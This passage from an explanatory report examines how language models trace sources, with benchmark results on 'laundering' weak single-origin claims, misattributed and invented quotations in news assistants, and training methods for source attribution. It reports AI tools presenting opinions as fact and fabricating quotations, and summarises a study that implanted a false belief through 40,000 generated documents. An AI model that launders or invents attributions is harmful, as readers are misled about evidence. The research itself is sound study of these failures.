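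GPT-4o-mini laundered 96 of the 100 weak claims, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 laundered none. All twelve models accepted most of the controls, so the three that laundered none weren't simply rejecting everything. Sonnet accepted the fewest controls, 79%. Some of its refusals cited the pages' made-up web addresses, and it accepted 98% when asked a plainer question.

Six of the models laundered more than half of the weak claims. In 79% of those answers, they justified their confidence by citing agreement among several sources. When one of the pages carried an editor's note saying the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, laundering almost disappeared, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 4%. These models can act on a conclusion about provenance when a page states it, but they usually fail to draw that conclusion from the pages and apply it themselves.

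### Can the models identify a relayed report?

The researchers tested identification separately. They described how news passed from a witness through up to six other people, and the model had to label each person's knowledge as direct observation, testimony or hearsay. The test used "testimony" for people who heard the news directly from the witness and "hearsay" for those who heard it from someone else. In this report's terms, only the witness can give primary testimony, and anyone else who passes the news on gives a secondhand report.

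Its labels for groups of pages are easier to translate. "Independent primary sources" means primary testimony from separate origins. "Single unverified origin" and "circular reporting" are forms of *source dependence*, in which several reports share an origin, so their agreement adds little or no evidence.

With the faulty definition of "testimony" corrected, GPT-5.5, o3, Sonnet and Opus made no mistakes on any chain. Other models often labeled hearsay as testimony. GPT-4o-mini did so for 44 of 60 people.

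Listing who told whom had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's errors of this kind fell from 15 to 1. GPT-4o made none when it had to reconstruct the chain from shuffled sentences, but it made 29 when it was given the list, and its accuracy fell steadily with distance from the witness. The paper doesn't explain why, but the result suggests that a list is not always easier for a model to use than prose.

Wording also affected the results of another test, in which researchers asked models how many independent primary sources supported a claim when the right answer was none. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in 3 of 30 cases, and in 14 it named the anonymous origin as a primary source. That label would be reasonable in a library, where "primary" can mean the original document, but the instructions specified sources that established the claim.

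Still, misreading does not explain most of the laundering by the better models. GPT-4o laundered 72 of the 100 weak claims in its ordinary answers, but when asked to label the provenance of the same pages, it labelled 97 of the weak origins and all 96 controls correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash laundered 29 of the weak claims, yet labelled every case correctly.

### Changing only the links

The main scenarios can't show what the careful models were responding to. A model might reject the bronze figure because it followed the citations back to the blog, or only because it noticed the blogger's admission.

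To separate these explanations, the researchers made 100 pairs of five-page sets about more invented claims. The two sets in a pair have the same neutral text in the same order and differ only in what two of the pages cite. In one set, all the citations lead back to one register entry, and in the other they lead to two independent entries. The table shows how many claims each model presented as established, next to its laundering rate in the main test.

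| Model | Laundered in the main test | Established, one origin | Established, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 5% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 76 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100 | 100 |
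| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 99 | 99 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers decisively when the links changed. In a separate test, Gemini called 18 claims established when they had one origin and 99 when they had two.

Sonnet and Haiku gave the most surprising results. They had laundered almost nothing in the main test, but here they accepted more than half of the claims that rested on one origin. Their earlier caution must have come mostly from the origin's description of itself. Such caution works when a blogger admits to guessing, but many people on the web guess without admitting it. In another version, the researchers rewrote the original pages as personal notes whose authors called the figure a guess. No model then accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, even when two separate authors had guessed the same figure.

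Some models did not use provenance that they had identified correctly. When asked separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 cases and the two origins in 97, yet it accepted nearly every claim whether there was one origin or two.

Accepting a claim with one origin was less clearly a mistake in this test, because the origin was now a sober, dated register entry, and one such entry is enough for many questions. A model that accepted both versions may have decided that it didn't need the second entry. Opus, by contrast, rejected half of the claims that had two entries. The test shows whether the links change a model's answer, but not how much evidence a claim should need to count as "established".

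### How a summary loses the verdict

The researchers tried several kinds of help on 30 of the weak-origin scenarios. An instruction to trace the sources was enough for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 claims when it was given a list of all the citation links, 6 when it was told which pages were the origins, and 4 when it wrote out its own diagnosis in a structured form. It laundered none only when the prompt stated the verdict, such as "single unverified origin".

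AI systems often divide research between models, with one reading the pages and another writing the answer. To imitate this, the researchers had four OpenAI models write a short summary of the search results and then answer the question from that summary alone. In a second version, each model also filled in a record of the claim's provenance and answered from both. In a third, Claude Opus supplied the summary and the record.

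| Model | Weak origins it recognised in its own record | Laundered from its own summary | Laundered with its own record added | Laundered with Opus's summary and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o could identify a weak origin almost every time, but its summaries usually left that information out, so it couldn't use it when writing the answer. Adding its own verdict to the summary nearly solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini gained less because most of its verdicts were wrong.

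With Opus's record, the four models also accepted every control. A fixed English sentence worked as well as structured data containing the same information. When the researchers instead had Opus explain the provenance in a freely written summary, the four models again laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of 384 controls. In these summaries, Opus sometimes added doubts that the evidence didn't justify.

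The answering models got these perfect scores by relying on the records. In another run, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the records and mislabelled 41 weak origins as independent sources. The four models then laundered between 39 and 41 claims each, almost exactly the mislabelled ones. A separate record therefore shifts the task of judging origins to the model that reads the pages, which has to do it accurately. It doesn't have to be the most expensive model, since GPT-5-mini labelled all 100 weak origins correctly.

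The record also had no label for a claim that rests on one good source and several copies of it, though such claims must be common. The researchers have since added a field for the number of independent sources. Each record covered a single claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a long report whose paragraphs each have a different mix of sources.

### From invented alloys to the web

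Inventing the claims helps because a model can't recognise Karneth bronze and must rely on the pages, but it also makes the exact laundering rates hard to generalise. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new scenarios to the same specification, GPT-4o-mini laundered 11 and 14 of 30, far below its original 96%. The five careful models laundered none. The difference between the careful models and the other commercial ones therefore seems reliable, though the rates depend on who writes the scenarios.

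A bigger problem is that every page in *LaunderBench* shows what it cites. Real pages often copy without a link, so even a model that used links perfectly would first have to work out which page copied which. The search may also never return the original source. In a small trial, Claude Haiku laundered none of 30 claims when it could see the original source with its caveat, but 5 when it saw only confident copies.

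The researchers also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, such as the false story that a man called Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. When given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. When the researchers added a page that exposed the problem, GPT-4o-mini presented one as established and Opus presented none.

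For ten of the cases, the researchers instead added the old version of the Wikipedia article where the claim first appeared, without a source. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of the claims, treating the unsourced origin as another page supporting the claim. In six of the ten cases, Wikipedia had at some point cited pages that repeated its own claim.

These cases suggest that the failure isn't limited to invented material, but there are too few to show how common it is. It's also unclear whether the model was reading the provenance or remembering the answer, since Opus recalled some of the hoaxes without being told.

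### Whose words were they?

A model that works from its own notes also has to identify them as its own. If it mistakes its earlier guess for something the user said, it may treat the guess as a second source that supports its answer.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this with six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The prompt supplied both words in some word pairs, and in others the model had to think of the second. The researchers then asked the models where the second word had come from.

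When asked straight after each pair, every model recognised its own words 100% of the time. Results for supplied words varied, mainly because some models had failed to copy the word correctly.

In another experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They now identified 66.4% of the supplied words correctly but only 47.6% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76.3% and 38.5%.

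Most of the models could barely tell supplied words from their own and tended to say that any word had come from outside. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was much better at telling the two apart.

Telling the models whether each answer was right closed the average gap, at about 57% for both kinds of word. But Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong answer more often than the right one. Llama 3.3 became more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it was now more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

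Single words are an artificial test, and a sentence of research notes offers many more clues about who wrote it. The researchers also kept the software's default limit on how much of the conversation a model could see, so in the longer runs the models may have lost sight of some early pairs. None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026. But the experiment shows that a model's ability to recognise its own words immediately is a poor guide to whether it will recognise them later in the same conversation. A system that keeps long notes would do better to label each note with its author than to ask the model later who wrote it.

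## Do models keep the attribution when they summarise or quote?

A model that summarises a news article seldom has to work out who made each claim, because the article usually says so. It only has to keep that information in its own text. Take this invented newspaper passage:

*The Marsh Lane plant is unsafe, the union said on Monday. "We told the managers about the valves in March," said its secretary, Ana Ruiz. The company said that a government inspector had passed the valves in April.*

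A model could produce any of these from it:

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful summary | The union says the Marsh Lane plant is unsafe, but the company says an inspector passed its valves. |
| Attribution dropped | The Marsh Lane plant is unsafe, although an inspector passed its valves. |
| Wrong speaker | A government inspector says the Marsh Lane plant is unsafe. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "The managers ignored our warnings about the valves," said Ana Ruiz. |

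The faithful summary is still a secondhand report, but its reader knows that both sides have a stake and whom to ask for evidence. Without the attributions, the summary presents two disputed claims as facts, and the reader can no longer tell that only the company reported the inspection. If the plant is unsafe, a fact-checker who looks only for false statements may find nothing wrong.

If a summary names the wrong speaker, readers can give the claim the wrong weight. Suppose the union would call the plant unsafe 90% of the time if it were unsafe and, because of a dispute with the company, 45% of the time if it weren't. The union's statement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a reader who started at even odds should now think there is a 67% chance that the plant is unsafe. If the same statement came from an inspector as reliable as the bridge engineer, that chance would be 90%. If the summary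 leaves out the speaker, the reader has to guess which likelihood ratio applies.

The quotation marks in the last output indicate that the words are exactly Ruiz's. She said that she had told the managers about the valves, but she did not say that they ignored her. The managers may now blame her for an accusation she never made, and other writers may copy it as her own statement, as they copy misquotations in scholarship and court filings.

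A summary can safely drop some attributions. For example, "According to FIFA, three countries hosted the 2026 World Cup" suggests doubt about a fact nobody disputes. Attribution matters when a claim is an opinion, is disputed, or has only one source.

### Opinions that became facts

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three AI tools on the kind of document search a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about the campaign to ban TikTok in the United States, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. Their five questions ranged from asking for the main arguments for a ban to asking for specific testimony in a court case, with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except with ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

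Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error that the researchers classed as a hallucination, meaning plausible text that the documents didn't support. These were 4 of ChatGPT's 10 answers, 6 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15 and 2 of the 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages in the user's documents. Together, the 12 answers contained about 36 errors, roughly two thirds of them Gemini's.

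A few quotations were invented, but most errors did not involve made-up names or figures. Some described a document in ways that nothing in it supported, for instance as written for a general audience. Others were what the researchers call "attribution drift". A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and the worries of someone quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool indicated that a claim was a view but not whose it was, using phrases such as "is seen as".

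The paper doesn't count attribution drift separately, so the share of answers with errors (30%) is not the rate of lost attributions. Some of the losses may also be less serious than they sound. In an answer to "What are the most dominant arguments for banning TikTok?", a reader will probably take "TikTok threatens national security" as the view of people who want a ban, though she won't learn whether it came from a judge or a lobbyist.

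Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower error rate. That is plausible, but the tools also run on different models and handle documents differently, and one researcher judged all the answers. The numbers are also small enough that, if the three tools were equally prone to error, a result this favourable to NotebookLM would occur about 7% of the time.

Citations also don't prevent attribution drift. Hagar and colleagues saw it both in tools that retrieve passages and in tools that read every document in full. A claim has *citation support* if the cited page contains it. "The Marsh Lane plant is unsafe", with a link to the newspaper, has citation support because those words are on the page, but a reader has to follow the link to discover that the union said them.

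### Which attributions are easy to miss?

One possible cause of attribution drift is that models overlook the attribution. Researchers at Santa Clara University tested this by giving models whole news articles and asking for every statement the reporter had taken from a source. For each statement, the model also had to give the source's type, name and title, and any text that explained why the source was in the story. The researchers call this explanation the *source justification*, which might be a witness's presence at an event or a phrase such as "three people who were on the call".

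Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, compared six models with human annotations of 557 statements from 34 articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, finding 76.6% of the statements, and Llama 3.1 405B did worst, with 52.9%. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, extended the test to 13 models and 645 statements from 43 articles. These are some of the results:

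| Model | Statements found | Type of source | Name | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 88.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 90.5% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 92.5% | 87.9% | 49.3% |

The last three columns cover only the statements that a model found, so they make the models look better than they are. Multiplying each model's score for finding statements by its score for naming their sources gives at most about 68% for any of the 13 models.

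The models did well on direct quotations with "said" and on statements introduced by "according to" and the name of an organisation, but worse when the attribution was less conventional. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all missed a sentence beginning "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". They also missed one in which a member of a university's governing board stressed that she was speaking for herself, not the university. A summary that left out this qualification could present her personal view as the university's position.

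Anonymous sources caused a different problem. When someone leaks an email to a reporter, the article may quote the email's author by name without naming the leaker. With early versions of the first study's prompt, the models gave the email's author as the source, which was wrong by the study's definitions because the researchers wanted the leaker. In this report's terms, however, the author gives primary testimony about their own views and the leaker is a relay, so the models' answer would help a reader trace the claim to its origin. A good summary would mention both the author and the leak.

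The researchers call anonymous sources the "most difficult" type and made the models look for them first. Once the prompt included definitions and examples, the models could recognise phrases such as "two people familiar with the board's deliberations". The benchmark doesn't show how much harder these sources are, because only 17 of its 645 statements have an anonymous source and it doesn't score those statements separately.

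Source justifications were the hardest part for every model. In a story about OpenAI, three models missed the text explaining that Sam Altman's complaint came from an email to colleagues that *The New York Times* had seen. Without that text, a reader can't tell how the newspaper learned of the complaint. The best score was 56.2%, but this may overstate the model's ability because about half of the statements have no justification. If the scoring counts a correct blank as right, a model that left every answer blank would score about 50%. People also find justifications harder, and the student annotators agreed on them less than on anything else.

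Newer models were not consistently better at finding statements. Claude 4 Sonnet found fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 found fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off, and all of them predate the strongest models of late 2026. The first study also measures only the share of annotator-marked statements that a model found, so a model could score 100% by listing every sentence in the article.

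Listing attributions is also a different task from summarising. A model might leave "Several of them said" off its list but keep it in a summary, or list it and then omit it from the summary.

### Wrong speakers and invented quotations in news answers

A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), looked at answers to ordinary questions about the news. It was a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and then rated 2,709 answers. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work, but they also know their own articles best.

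They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. This figure includes answers with no sources at all and links to pages that didn't contain the claim, so it mostly measures problems other than dropped attributions. Gemini also raised the figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined (24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity).

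The journalists found phrases such as "according to Radio France" that were false or impossible to verify in 54% of Gemini's answers. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged this. The EBU report suggests that Gemini sometimes responded to the request only by naming the broadcaster, without linking to anything it had published.

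The closest measure of attribution loss is the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact, which was 6%. In one, Copilot stated that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. In another, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it.

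The 6% probably understates the problem because it is a share of all answers, including answers to questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from, that give an assistant few opinions to misreport. Individual broadcasters' figures ranged from 1% to 17%, probably partly because some journalists judged more strictly than others.

Some answers named the wrong speaker. ChatGPT said that President Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. More often in the report's examples, the assistant named the broadcaster that had reported a remark instead of the person who made it. Copilot attributed a finding about wildfires to the German broadcaster ZDF, though it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among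 the critics of Viktor Orbán because SVT had reported on the criticism, which made the broadcaster appear to have taken a side.

Direct quotations were worse. Of the 1,053 answers that contained them, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

Perplexity gave three faulty quotations when asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Two, attributed to the Unite union and Birmingham City Council, were not in the cited articles and appear to be invented. The third was a paraphrase in quotation marks. Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity wrote that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The meaning is close, but Perplexity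 dropped the word "savage", which shows how angry she was, and listed the paraphrase under the heading "Key Quotes".

People can contribute to such errors too. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing the tariffs as a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who rated the answer thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from them. If so, ChatGPT turned the reporters' paraphrase into a quotation.

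EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, lists these errors as invented, altered and misattributed quotations. It also notes that Perplexity sometimes repeated a source's exact words without quotation marks, so a reader would take them for the assistant's own summary.

The BBC ran an earlier test on answers from December 2024. Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles in that test were altered or missing from the cited article. This figure is not comparable with the later 12%, which is a share of answers rather than of quotations.

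The EBU report compares the BBC's own ratings in the two rounds. The share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The improvement is probably real, although the second round had only 237 BBC answers. Some assistants had changed from a paid version to a free one, but that presumably would not have made their answers better.

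### Checking a quotation and checking a paraphrase

A simple program could have flagged all three of Perplexity's quotations without understanding the text. It would search the cited article for the exact words between the quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style. If a quotation contained an ellipsis, it would search for each part separately.

When the search fails, the Levenshtein distance, which Vincent and colleagues use to compare names, can help separate an altered quotation from an invented one. It is the smallest number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A short distance suggests that the speaker said something similar, but it doesn't show that the change is harmless, since replacing one character turns "11 millimetres" into "17 millimetres".

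"Balanced and fair" would pass an exact-match test, because the words are in the cited article and the program doesn't check who said them. If a newspaper has misquoted someone, an exact copy of the misquotation will also pass. An accurate translation will fail, which matters for a study in 14 languages.

String matching is a poor way to check whether a paraphrase keeps the attribution, because a paraphrase has no fixed wording to search for. It would reject "Workers' representatives called the factory dangerous", which fairly reports the union's statement about Marsh Lane but shares almost no words with the original. It would also accept "The Marsh Lane plant is unsafe", which matches the first six words of the newspaper passage exactly but is misleading because it drops the attribution.

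Other software compares meanings by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how similar the lists are. Vincent and colleagues counted a statement as found if its similarity to the human annotation was at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. This works well enough for checking whether a model has picked out the right sentence, but less well for detecting a dropped attribution, because "the plant is unsafe" and "the union said the plant is unsafe" are nearly identical apart from the attribution.

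Checking a paraphrase means judging whether the source attributes the claim to the same speaker and whether the summary sounds more certain than the source. The speaker's name may be several sentences away, with only "she also warned" beside the claim. Another language model can make these judgements, but it may miss the same unusual attributions as the model that wrote the summary.

Hagar and colleagues recommend that newsrooms require a marker beside every claim that points to the supporting passage. If the tool also copies out that passage, a program can confirm that it exists, and a person can compare it with the paraphrase without searching the whole document. A model that receives only another model's summary can't make this comparison. The copied passage also has to be long enough to include the attribution. If the tool returns only the first six words of the article about Marsh Lane,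 the program will confirm them, but the person checking won't see that the union said them.

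## What becomes of a claim's source when a model learns it in training?

When a model answers from memory, a reader has no source article to check the answer against, as they would with a summary. The model usually cannot identify where it learned the claim.

Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, only to make the next word of a page more likely. If a page reads "The bridge has an 11-millimetre crack", the adjustment makes "11-millimetre" more likely after "The bridge has an". This procedure doesn't reward the model for recording which page the sentence came from.

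A model often gets little information about a claim's source during training. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that training text typically arrives in no particular order and without source labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. A sober tone may suggest an encyclopedia, but anyone can imitate it.

Training on each page also adjusts the same weights. The finished model contains only the accumulated result of these adjustments, much like a total of 12 that could have come from adding 7 and 5 or 8 and 4. If forty sites copy the encyclopedia's sentence about the crack, each copy pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, and the model has no separate record of the engineer's own note.

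A model may still be able to attribute the measurement of the crack to the engineer, because some of its training text did. But that attribution is just another claim the model has learned, possibly from a page that copied it. People are in the same position when they know that Darwin proposed natural selection but have never read him.

### Two outlets and two tags

Early experiments tested whether a model could at least learn during training that one source is more reliable than another. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. They trained GPT-3 on these descriptions, each preceded by the outlet's name. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet named. A fixed share of these matched TechNews,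 and the rest matched BusinessNews. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews matched all of the unattributed descriptions, 100% when it matched 90% of them, 92% when it matched 75%, and 60% when the two outlets were equally reliable. If a model has to choose, it is sensible to nearly always follow the more reliable outlet, even if that outlet is right only 75% of the time.

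However, the model only had to repeat a description. When the team asked models to behave like the chatbot that the better outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive. Outlets also counted as "reliable" only because they agreed with the unattributed text, so an outlet that repeated a popular mistake would have looked reliable too.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source's past reliability can also change how much a model absorbs from later training. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Training sentences linked each string to a name and began with one of two tags, also random strings. The links given under the first tag always fitted the other training text, which might say that xyz was a queen, while those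 under the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on links for new people, using both tags but giving no other information about these people. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the people introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it grew with model size and disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which links were right.

To look for a record of the tag inside the model, the team also trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had accompanied a string, using the model's internal activity as it processed a question about that string. The classifier failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the tag came after the string. A more complex classifier might have succeeded in the first case too, but the result suggests that a source can influence what a model learns without leaving a record that the model could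 report.

In a later and more realistic test, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They rewrote the documents so that the claim came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody identifiable. The model adopted the claim about equally readily in all three cases. On some tests, the training had less effect when everyday language replaced technical language, but how directly and consistently the documents supported the claim mattered more.

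These results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model evidence about which tag to trust, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only the names in documents that all agreed. After 40,000 documents in favour of a claim, a source's reputation may add little, though it might matter more where sources disagree.

### Training a model to name the page

If ordinary training doesn't preserve the source, developers can try adding it to the text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did this with 100,000 invented documents, each containing facts about several fictional people. Each document's identifier combined the first letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained a small model on all the documents, taught it to answer questions about half of them with an identifier,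 and tested it on the other half.

Putting a document's identifier only at its start or end worked poorly, probably because the model associated it with the whole document rather than with any single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But this made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding the identifier only once also gave reasonable results if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

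Each fact appeared in only one of the original documents, so every question had a single right source. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents and used their titles as identifiers. Appending the title to each passage barely helped. They had much more success with a method they call active indexing, which adds generated practice text. Some of it asks for facts from a named document, and some combines facts from several documents and cites each one. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct:

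| | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title appended | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The Wikipedia column shows how a model can name the right page without remembering where it learned a fact. Wikipedia titles are mostly the names of things, so a model asked about the Eiffel Tower can guess that a page is called "Eiffel Tower". Titles of scientific papers are harder to guess. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for answer accuracy on the papers but cited none of them correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers restricted the Qwen models to titles that existed and had a language model write the titles of some web pages.

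A model can also memorise more titles without getting better at naming the source of its own answers. With more repetitions of the invented documents and their appended titles, a model's success at naming the title of a complete document rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, while its success at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%.

Even a correct citation of this kind shows only that the cited source supports the claim. If the training text pairs the sentence about the crack with the encyclopedia's title, the model will learn to cite the encyclopedia.

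### Web addresses as labels

Other researchers have labelled pages to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as one trained in the usual way on 50% more data.

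The model did learn something about websites. On one common-sense test, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But invented addresses could help too, and the researchers concluded that the labels mainly group pages from the same source.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses speed up training, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the site's name and the rest of the address both contribute. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that, in artificial languages, labels help when the prompt is long enough for the model to infer the missing context.

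None of this teaches a model to cite. Gao and colleagues never scored the model on predicting a page's address, so the address affected how it processed the page, but it never had to recall the address. A model trained this way may be better at recognising the kind of page a claim would appear on, but that is far from identifying the page it learned the claim from.

### Searching the training text

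Researchers can search a model's training text instead of asking the model, if the developer makes that text available. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose 3.2 billion training documents are public. It looks for long, unusual stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. A sorted index speeds up the search, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

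In one example, the tool matches a sentence saying that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a reader can open the original web page to judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matches as causes of the answer, evidence for it or citations. The model might have learned the fact from a differently worded page, and the matching page might be wrong.

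Other methods estimate which texts influenced an answer. Training on a passage would change each weight by some amount, and so would training on the answer itself. If the lists of changes are g₁ and g₂, a simple measure of influence is

(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

which is 1 when the two would change the weights in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a refined version of this measure on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text.

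They compared the influence method with an ordinary word search. The search was better at finding passages that state a fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of the facts, versus 51.5% for the influence method. But the passages the influence method found had more effect on the model's answer. One more training step on a passage from its top ten raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, versus 0.83 for the search.

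The influential passages did not always state the fact. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, in which case it did not learn the fact from any page. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models improve, so such cases may be less common in stronger models.

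Word search also has an advantage when questions and documents share distinctive names. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed that overlap by consistently altering the training facts, and influence-style methods then did better than search. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with decoys that covered the same subjects but omitted or changed the key facts. Its best method put a correct document in the top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best text search.

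That test counts a paraphrase of the original article as a correct answer. This is reasonable if the goal is to find text that supports a claim, but a perfect score would not show that a method can tell an original from a copy. Copies also make tracing harder. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant documents lower the accuracy of the methods it tested.

Suppose the training text contains forty copies of the encyclopedia's sentence about the crack but not the engineer's note, which was never online. A word search will find copies, and an influence method may divide the credit among them, but neither can find the note. Even if the note is in the training text, a word search could miss it because it may be worded differently, and a match does not show which page came first. OLMoTrace picks ten documents at random when a stretch of text has more than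 ten matches, so it could leave out the original. To find the origin, someone still has to compare dates and follow citations from page to page.

### Is an unsourced answer testimony?

When a person makes a claim without giving a source, the listener can at least hold that person responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible in this way for a language model's claims, and therefore about whether its answers are testimony.

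Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) supports the case against, although it is about people. Moran argued that a speaker who tells someone something assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. The engineer and the journalist both did this when they reported the crack. A model that learned from their sentences did not take on that responsibility, and it may have blended their words with those of people who were guessing.

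Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn apply a similar idea to language models in *AI Assertion*. They argue that assertion requires output whose function is to describe the world, and a speaker whom others can sanction for getting it wrong. In their view, a model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for accuracy may fix that, but the model still fails the second.

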